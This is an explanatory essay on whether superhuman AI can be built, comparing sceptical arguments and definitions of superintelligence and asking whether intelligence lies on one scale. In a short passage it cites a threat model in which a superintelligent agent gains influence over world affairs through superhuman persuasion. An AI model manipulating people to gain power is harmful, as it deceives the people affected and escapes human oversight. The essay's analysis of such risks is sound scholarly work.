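# Can superhuman AI be built? The case that it cannot, and what would settle the question

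## The claim and the five things it can mean

Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, would do better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing, programming and making decisions. The ambition is about as old as the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists that forecast with several others that failed, and describes the collapses in funding that followed. Confidence has since returned. According to the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, many people who work on AI now expect systems far more capable than any human within a few years. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer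 scientists think such a system will probably never exist.

### Some terms

Most of the current dispute concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple interconnected units. Its output depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. In pre-training, developers have the network predict what comes next in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm, not a person, adjusts the weights after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers refine it on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward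 may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. An automatic check can reward a solution that no human has written down, so training is not limited to imitating people.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer for running code, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

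Headlines often call an AI system "superhuman" because it beat the human score on a benchmark, a standardised test for comparing AI systems. Such a score is weaker evidence than it looks, because test questions can leak into the training data and a test may cover only a small part of the skill it is named after. By 2021 the best machines had passed the human scores on well-known tests of reading comprehension, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell points out that the humans were typically crowd workers researchers had hired online, and many of the tests allowed a machine to score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

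Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI does many. This difference in breadth is easy to confuse with a difference in level of ability. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but does nothing else. A chatbot can do many tasks, but that alone does not make it better than the best humans at any of them. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, call the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged", because the same system could earn gold-medal scores in a mathematics olympiad and let a simple error derail a longer project. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for the extreme case, "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted applications and far below human ability elsewhere. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually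 means a system with roughly human breadth and level of ability. It need not be superhuman, though an argument that nobody can build AGI normally also applies to superhuman AI.

All of these definitions concern performance, and whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question. A chess program's win counts whether or not the program experiences anything. The word "understanding" is harder to leave out of the discussion. Mitchell argues that neural networks do not understand their data in the human sense, and cites their strange errors as evidence. Those errors are relevant here because they are failures of performance, but a lack of understanding that never affected an answer would not be.

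### Five readings

People who say that superhuman AI cannot be built may mean any of the following.

1. The phrase is meaningless. If intelligence is not a single quantity, then "more intelligent than humans" describes nothing, and nobody can build to a description that nothing would satisfy. The writer Kevin Kelly, who listed the assumptions behind superhuman AI in an essay on his site The Technium, has pressed a version of this: intelligence has no agreed measure, so talk of its exponential growth has no content. That is how Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, summarise him.
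2. Physics or mathematics rules it out, as physics rules out a perpetual-motion machine. No budget would help. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, say that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists and do not appeal to a soul or to anything else outside physics.
3. It is infeasible at any affordable cost. Logic and physics allow it, but it would take more time, data, energy or money than anyone could ever spend. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human cognition may be a form of computation and say they have proved that creating it artificially is intractable, which means that no method keeps the cost manageable on every case as the cases get larger. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof.
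4. Present methods will not reach it. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks that many key innovations are missing and that making language models larger will not supply them.
5. It is merely far off, by decades or, on some of the views that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect, by hundreds or thousands of years.

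Only the claims of meaninglessness, impossibility in principle and permanent infeasibility support the conclusion that superhuman AI cannot be built at all. A sceptic who thinks language models are a dead end would also have to show that no other method exists or will be found. Newport does not argue this. He says that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines are possible, and he insists that language models are only one part of AI. A sceptic who says that superhuman AI is a long way off, even three hundred years, accepts that it can be built.

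The three stronger claims are not all compatible, either. If "superhuman AI" has no meaning, no theorem can show that it is impossible, because there is nothing for the theorem to be about. The claim that the term is meaningless is also the easiest to answer. A definition by tasks, like the one at the start, involves no quantity of intelligence, and someone who accepts it has to argue about impossibility or cost instead.

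The claim about cost has to cover every future budget and every future method, because "too expensive in 2026" only means "far off". The line between impossible and infeasible is also blurred in practice. Landgrebe and Smith use the word "impossible", but they grant that a brain might be simulable in principle and base their case on the claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models.

Much of the scepticism current in 2026 is of the weaker sorts. Williams, who is sceptical that superintelligence is imminent, separates doubts about the speed and scale of AI progress from doubts about its direction. The sceptical arguments he knows of show at most that progress will be slower than enthusiasts expect, and the resulting systems more uneven and less powerful. Even if all of that is true, superhuman AI could still be built.

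### The sceptical argument in four premises

The case for "unlikely ever" is spread over many writers who do not all agree with one another. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. The superiority that machines have over humans so far is narrow.
2. Narrow superiority is no step towards general superiority.
3. A barrier blocks every route to general ability.
4. Even for a machine that reached the human level, there would be little room above it.

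Therefore general superhuman AI is unlikely ever to be built.

The AI researcher François Chollet gave an early statement of the premise that existing superiority is narrow. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that the systems of the day were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go and sorting images into 10,000 known categories. His examples are dated, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people still tend to treat commercial systems that beat humans on particular benchmarks as specialised agents, unlike humans or animals. This is the only one of the four premises that simply describes current technology, so new systems can make it false without anyone refuting an argument. The results of 2026 have cast doubt on it, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with the general-purpose model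 Claude.

Mitchell holds that narrow success is no step towards general ability. She lists systems that people announced as first steps: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and the language model GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, moves it along a continuum that ends in real intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy complain that anyone can trivialise any progress in this way. They have a point, because the comparison assumes that narrow successes do not lead to general ability, and nobody knows whether that is true of language models. But their complaint does not show that narrow successes do lead there. If Mitchell's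 premise is true, we cannot infer future successes from past ones. It gives no reason to think that general ability is out of reach, and Mitchell does not say that it is. In 2021 she called it an open debate whether larger networks and more data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about a barrier. Landgrebe and Smith hold the strongest form of it, that human intelligence is the product of a complex system of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. Any such argument needs a barrier that blocks every method of building superhuman AI. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs* restates the result of van Rooij and colleagues as the claim that no system can acquire human-like ability by learning from examples. A proof of that claim would be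 remarkable and would count against the main method of the last fifteen years, but it would take a further argument covering the alternatives to show that superhuman AI can never be built.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on a paper with Sayash Kapoor, supplies the premise about how much room there is above human ability. He sorts the limits on human ability into three kinds. In chess the limit is computational, so a machine can win by calculating further ahead than people can. In writing he thinks the limit is intrinsic to the task, so extra computing power would improve little. In medical research the limit is knowledge, and a faster thinker would still lack facts that nobody has yet collected. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. How far this holds is an empirical question, and the evidence can be hard to interpret. In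 *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI beat elite debaters, but its advantage collapsed when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed.

This premise also doesn't establish the conclusion, because it leaves some room, however little, above human performance. A system that beat the best humans by a small margin at nearly everything would be superhuman by definition, and Narayanan's point would then be about how much difference it made to the world.

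If the barrier turned out not to exist, the two premises about narrowness would show only that the record so far is no evidence for general superhuman AI. To conclude that such AI is unlikely, a sceptic would need some other ground, perhaps the general presumption against extraordinary predictions that Williams also cites.

### What depends on the answer

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a superhuman system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, considers an AI that still depends on human industry for its energy and hardware, and that gains influence over world affairs through superhuman persuasion. Such arguments fail if no superhuman system can exist, but arguments about weaker systems are unaffected. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that in 2025 several developers added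 safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, expects real damage from companies that run reckless experiments in pursuit of it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who take superintelligence seriously, agree that an AI without general ability can still be destructive. A risk argument based on persuasion may need only a machine that is superhuman at persuading people and merely competent at everything else, so a proof that no machine can surpass humans at nearly everything would not refute it.

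## What "superhuman" can mean

Two people can agree that superhuman AI would do better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and still disagree about whether a particular machine qualifies. The phrase leaves five things open:

- the comparison class, meaning the humans on the other side of the contest and the tools they may use
- the range of tasks
- the margin by which the system has to win
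- the time and money it may use
- whether it must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them

A different choice on any one of these can turn a yes into a no.

### What each choice changes

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says there is no such thing as a "human level" because people differ so much at any kind of mental work. A definition can avoid this problem by naming a reference person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. That may be a good way to recognise AGI, but it cannot register anything superhuman because the scale stops at the well-educated adult.

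Superhuman AI has to outperform the best humans, which can mean two things. The system might have to beat the best person at each task, such as Magnus Carlsen at chess and somebody else at tax law. Or it might only have to be more capable overall than any one person, which is much easier because nobody is an expert in everything. A machine with the skill of an ordinary expert in every field would be worse than the leading specialist in each, but it would have a broader range than any human has ever had. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), accepts that this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though it falls short of the report's own definition.

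"Superhuman" can also mean better than a group of people. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is collective, since no scientist or engineer works alone and groups can outperform their most capable members. It therefore calls comparing AI with an individual a category error. A society is harder to outperform than a person, but if a machine outdid every individual at nearly everything, the fact that a large institution could still beat it would only weakly support the sceptic's case. Machines can also work in groups. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

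Whichever humans an AI is compared with, the comparison must also specify what tools they can use. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Better technology improves human performance, which raises the threshold for "superhuman". If people can use any tool, no AI could exceed that threshold because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

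*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) distinguishes four ranges of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. Some companies use economic measures instead. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and *Keep the Future Human* mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in revenue. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) objects to economic definitions because some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and a capable system might earn nothing for legal or social reasons.

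Adding tasks that humans can't do widens the range of the test but makes it easier to pass. People are poor at echolocation, so almost any sonar set beats them. With enough tasks like that, a machine could outperform humans on most of the list without facing real competition.

Authors usually indicate how much better than people a superhuman machine must be with only an adverb, such as "far" or "greatly". This can obscure whether people disagree, since someone who doubts that machines will ever be vastly better than people may still accept that they could be slightly better.

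Whether a victory matters in practice depends on time and cost. Chess is a finite game, so a short program that examined every possible continuation would play it perfectly, but its first move would take longer than a human lifetime. A time limit can also disadvantage the machine, as it did the AI debater that had to write at human speed.

If "superhuman" refers to what a machine can learn to do, rather than what it can already do, the definition needs a time limit. A few lines of code can write out every possible program, one after another, and test each. Eventually this would find a program that beats people at any task that a computer can do and a test can check. Without a time limit, those few lines would therefore count as able to learn almost anything.

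### Six definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His most famous argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". That argument relies on only one of the activities his definition covers. The definition sets no limit on cost, although cost worried him. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would provide more than a small fraction of that. He also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for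 twice the money.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. People now usually quote the definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires cognitive performance greatly above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of study notes on the book, warns that this definition is vague at first. It also changes the comparison from the best human brains to humans in general, although another passage, which Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes in a lecture critical of Bostrom, returns to "the best current human minds". The phrase "domains of interest" usefully excludes tasks that nobody cares about, but it leaves open whose interest counts.

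Morris and colleagues replaced the adverbs with percentiles. They rate a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an expert one the 90th and an exceptional one the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. They rate breadth separately, as narrow or general, and reserve the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems that are both general and superhuman. A general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks and be able to learn new skills. They expect the eventual threshold for "most" to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, but they don't specify it. The follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says the subject still lacks empirical grounding.

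Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, often use a scale that applies to one domain at a time. It runs from subhuman through par-human, where the machine is better in some ways and worse in others, to weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. A weakly superhuman system beats every human most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everybody by a significant margin, and nobody could improve on an optimal one. Some versions add a level called "efficient", at which human advice no longer helps the machine. This level is separate because a machine can beat every human and still benefit from human advice. Computers always beat people at chess by 2006, but a computer playing alone didn't start to beat a human and computer playing together until about 2016. On this scale, a superintelligence is strongly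 superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

Goldfeder and colleagues think AGI is a bad goal, partly because they consider human intelligence specialised. They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They leave others to define "useful", and in their abstract they narrow the scope to anything *important* that people can do. They would measure how quickly a system learns new skills rather than what it can already do, because a list of tasks never ends and anyone can time learning. I don't think this solves the problem.

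A tester would need an endless list of tasks to establish that a system can learn *any* task that people do. Learning quickly also doesn't guarantee superhuman performance, since a system might learn a hundred skills in an afternoon and remain a competent amateur at all of them.

Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding and most complete definition. Their ASI reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It does this on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010, which stops them from building a superintelligence first. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of people could not improve its performance, which is the "efficient" level applied to all tasks at once. They rejected this definition partly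 because people might keep improving an AI's results long after it had overtaken them.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Margin | Time and cost | Do or learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | the cleverest person | all intellectual activities | far | no limit | do |
| Bostrom, 2014 wording | humans, or the best current minds | virtually all domains of interest | great | no limit | do |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | every human | most cognitive tasks, exact share left open | any | no limit | do, including learning new skills |
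| Subhuman-to-optimal scale | every human | all cognitive domains | significant, unless play is optimal | no limit | do |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | humans | any human task, plus useful others | any | no limit, but faster learning scores higher | learn |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | virtually all | a clear step up | about a tenth of the experts' ten years; no limit on cost | do |

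None of the six definitions limits how much money or energy a machine may use. A machine that consumed the world's entire energy supply could satisfy any of them, so a sceptic who thinks superhuman AI is possible in principle but unaffordable can accept all six.

### Hard cases

A chess engine such as Stockfish is easy to classify. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman narrow AI, and it fails every definition that requires general ability because it can only play chess. Confusion arises only when someone leaves out the word "narrow" and calls it "superhuman AI".

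Large companies are harder to classify, because they do things that no individual can. Bostrom excluded them in 1998, arguing that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for instance. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that the answer depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts at once. But a company the size of Microsoft that took up Go in 2010 could have done little better than put forward its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense,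 and notes that Bostrom keeps the term "collective superintelligence" for groups much more powerful than any that exist. In any case, a company consists of people, and Morris and colleagues list Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that farms out small jobs to human workers, under "No AI".

Bostrom counts a human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain as one form of superintelligence, "speed superintelligence", according to *Superintelligence 5: Forms of Superintelligence*, from the same study notes on his book. Vinge called it "weak superhumanity" and thought that the strong kind would be profoundly different. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

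Whether the fast human counts as superhuman depends on how time is measured. If both sides get the same number of hours, a job that takes an expert one day gives the fast mind a thousand days, or nearly three years. That is long enough for an average person to learn a lot of accountancy, but perhaps not nearly long enough to match a leading mathematician. If both sides get the same amount of *thinking* time, the speed makes no difference. The fast mind looks weak against the opponents that Genewein and colleagues specify, who are ten thousand experts working for ten years. Together they put in 100,000 years of work. The machine has to finish in one year, in which a single fast mind would put in 1,000. A hundred copies would match the experts' total, although years of work do not simply add up. One fast thinker has the advantage on a problem that can't be split into parts, while a varied group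 may do better on one that needs different kinds of knowledge.

The next case is a system that beats every expert at 95% of tasks and fails badly at the rest. It fails Good's definition because of the word "all". Whether it meets Bostrom's depends on what "virtually all" means, and Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks is required. For Goldfeder and colleagues, its present failures don't matter so long as it could learn to do better. The 95% figure also depends on how someone divides the work into tasks, since law could count as one task or fifty.

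The missing 5% can keep a system from completing far more than 5% of projects. Suppose a project needs twenty different kinds of work, picked at random from the list. The chance that the system can do all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%, so nearly two projects in three would need outside help. This is a reason to test systems on whole projects as well as on fragments. A system that could not remember what it had done the day before might pass almost every short test but fail most long jobs, so it would score below 95% on a list of whole jobs.

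Finally, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a careful human, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw and many adults can play perfectly. The subhuman-to-optimal scale can classify this machine as optimal but not superhuman. Percentiles work badly here, since the machine only ties with skilled adults. Good's definition has a worse problem because, read literally, it requires a machine that far surpasses people at tic-tac-toe, which is impossible. The full definition of SAI has the same flaw, but the version about important tasks avoids it.

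Dominance solves this problem. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some, so it can tie on the others and still dominate.

| Definition | Chess engine | Large company | Human-level mind at 1,000 times the speed | Beats experts at 95%, fails the rest | Does the forced draw at tic-tac-toe disqualify every machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | no | no, not a machine | unclear whether speed counts as surpassing | no | yes, read literally |
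| Bostrom, 2014 wording | no | no | yes, as speed superintelligence | unclear | no |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | no, narrow only | no, not AI | depends on whether the tests are timed | unclear, share left open | no, "most" tasks are enough |
| Subhuman-to-optimal scale | in chess only | in some domains only | where speed is part of the contest | no | no, optimal play is enough |
| Goldfeder and colleagues, SAI | no | no, not AI | learns fast, but may not exceed the best | yes, if it can learn the rest | yes, in the full wording |
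| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | no | no, it is the opponent | no, too little work done in the time | unclear | no |
| Working definition (below) | no | no, not AI | only if the extra thinking time carries it past the best experts | yes, if the tasks are whole pieces of work | no, a tie is enough |

### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Some definitions of "superhuman" make superhuman AI trivially possible, so an enthusiast who relies on them tells the sceptic nothing new. If outperforming people at one task is enough, superhuman AI has existed for decades. If an organisation of people counts as a system, superhuman systems are older than computers. If a machine only has to be able to learn, with no limit on time, a program that tries every possible program comes close to qualifying.

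Other definitions make superhuman AI trivially impossible. One that requires an outright win at every conceivable task fails on tic-tac-toe, where a competent human can always force a draw, and on giving a truthful account of one's own human childhood. A definition that lets the humans use the machine also fails, because they can copy its answers and at least tie. Goldfeder and colleagues reject "anything computable" as a scope because finite resources would not allow strong performance on so many tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal agent with the highest possible average score over all computable tasks, but no computer can run it exactly. A sceptic who relies on any of these definitions is right that it cannot be met, but an enthusiast can reply that nobody was trying to build such a system.

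Bostrom's definition, the general level of Morris and colleagues, the much higher standard of Genewein and colleagues, and the subhuman-to-optimal scale all rule out the chess engine and the company without requiring the impossible. Whether anyone can build a machine that meets them depends on facts about minds, computers and the tasks.

### The working definition

From here on, superhuman AI means a single AI system that outperforms the best human at each of nearly all cognitive tasks, or ties where no better result is possible. The five choices in this definition are as follows.

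- The opponents are individuals, a different one for each task if need be. They may use ordinary tools, such as reference books and spreadsheets, but no AI.
- The tasks are whole pieces of mental work that people do and care about. Learning an unfamiliar job is one of them, and physical work is not.
- Any reliable margin is enough.
- The system takes no longer than the people do, and somebody could afford to build and run it.
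- It must be able to do the tasks. The potential to learn them some day does not count.

A single system can contain many programs or many copies of one program. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from specialist programs that engineers combine into larger systems. Such a combination would count as a single system if a user could give it any of the tasks without anyone having to choose or retrain a specialist.

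"Nearly all" is still vague, and a precise percentage wouldn't fix that, because the list of tasks would be vague instead. The system that beats every expert at 95% of whole jobs counts as superhuman. If it existed, someone who had predicted that no machine would ever surpass people across the board could hardly claim to have been right, though a sceptic may feel that counting it concedes too much.

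The working definition is less demanding than those of Good and of Genewein and colleagues. A machine that met it might still do worse than a large research institute. So even a sound argument that no machine could outperform ten thousand coordinated experts would not show that superhuman AI in this sense is impossible.

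## Whether intelligence can be compared on one scale

A definition based on tasks does not refer to a quantity called intelligence, so it avoids the objection that no such quantity exists. Critics may still find it evasive, because if nobody can say how much arithmetic is worth compared with poetry, the choice of tasks may rest on an unstated and arbitrary judgement about which abilities matter.

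### Against the ladder

Kevin Kelly pressed the complaint at length in 2017. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* he set five "heresies" against the beliefs he found among people who expect superhuman AI:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material.
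4. The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress depends on.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five claims were true, because a machine does not have to be humanlike or unlimited to outperform people. But if "smarter than humans" means nothing, the reply fails, because there would be no standard for the machine to meet.

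Kelly argues against a picture he attributes to Bostrom, in which intelligence is a line from a small animal to a genius, and AI will move up the line and pass the genius. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Biologists can instead draw the history of life as a disk with every living species on the rim, because the ancestors of a cockroach have been reproducing for as long as ours. The analogy is weak because species with equally long histories can still differ in ability, as a cheetah and a tortoise do in speed. Kelly has a better argument when he asks how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. Kelly says a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is dim in other ways.

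The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on one scale and has AI moving up it from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. They think "human level" is a poor mark for any scale. What counts as human level shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. Choosing humans as the standard is also arguably unprincipled, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, yet nobody uses them as the standard.

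Chilson and Schwitzgebel's most serious charge is that the idea of a single scale of intelligence is vague. Suppose researchers divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, test a system on all of them and combine the results. Their model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

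Comparing intelligence on one scale would be easier to defend if a single ability lay behind success at every kind of task. There is some evidence for such an ability in people, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, review psychologists' long debate about it. People who do well at one type of mental test tend to do well at others, and Charles Spearman named this correlation the g-factor, for general intelligence. Other psychologists proposed seven primary abilities, or as many as 120. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

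A correlation found in people need not hold in machines. Legg and Hutter describe a program with separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which could get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else. Language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think this shows human-level ability in all areas.

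Some researchers expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. For example, engineers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Experiments in 2019 found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, which challenged critics' claim that such mistakes proved the classifiers had learned nothing real. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, but people don't usually count those against human intelligence. Neither one bizarre mistake nor an IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general ability.

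### An attempt at a natural scale

If the trouble is that people choose the weights, perhaps mathematics could choose them instead. Legg and Hutter tried this. They start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward, so it could be a game, a job or a whole world. An agent's universal intelligence is

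$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action after any history of events
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1
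- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the sum of its weighted rewards over all the environments.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

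The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an answer of 58 would be marked wrong in an intelligence test.

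The formula gives sensible results for simple cases. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. The formula gives a higher score to a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, gets the highest possible score.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. A definition can still be sound even if people can only estimate the quantity it defines.

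The weights are a bigger problem. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in those at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

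The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so changing the language changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. For any routine a computer could follow, there is a language that puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the routine, and then never rewards it again. Under that language, an agent that follows the routine scores close to the maximum, however stupid it is, while AIXI scores close to the minimum.

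Such a language is contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick the natural one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective, which confirms the complaint about Model X and Model Y in an extreme form.

Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms on universal intelligence, their proposed measure, because so much of the brain is set up to process information from human senses. Even if universal intelligence could be measured perfectly, a machine could therefore beat us on it and still be worse than us at medicine, law and physics.

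### Comparing without a scale

There is probably no natural way to measure intelligence as a single number, but Princeton CITP replies that a comparison does not need one. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. The writer has no formula for combining these skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the writer at each of them, and so is better at playing centre field.

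A hypothetical example shows the difference between dominance and a high average. It compares three machines with the best humans, who score 70 on each of five tasks: arithmetic, translation, programming, medical diagnosis and running a long project.

| | Arithmetic | Translation | Programming | Diagnosis | Long project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
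| System B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Calculator | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall score is the sum of each task's result multiplied by its weight, where the weights sum to 1. The next table first gives every task a weight of 0.2, then gives the long project 0.6, then gives arithmetic 0.8. In the last two cases, the other tasks share the remaining weight equally.

| | Equal weights | 0.6 on the long project | 0.8 on arithmetic |
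|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 88 | 64 | 97 |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Calculator | 20 | 10 | 80 |

System A looks far superior to people, but it falls behind once long projects get more than half of the weight. The calculator scores higher than people once arithmetic gets a weight above 0.7. Anybody who says that A or the calculator is smarter than humans has chosen particular weights, and Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right to object if that person presents the choice as a fact about minds.

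System B ranks ahead of people however the tasks are weighted. Someone who thinks arithmetic is worthless and someone who thinks it is the essence of intelligence have to agree that B is ahead. Only dominance guarantees this agreement, because if a machine is worse than people at even one task, someone can put nearly all the weight on that task and rank people ahead.

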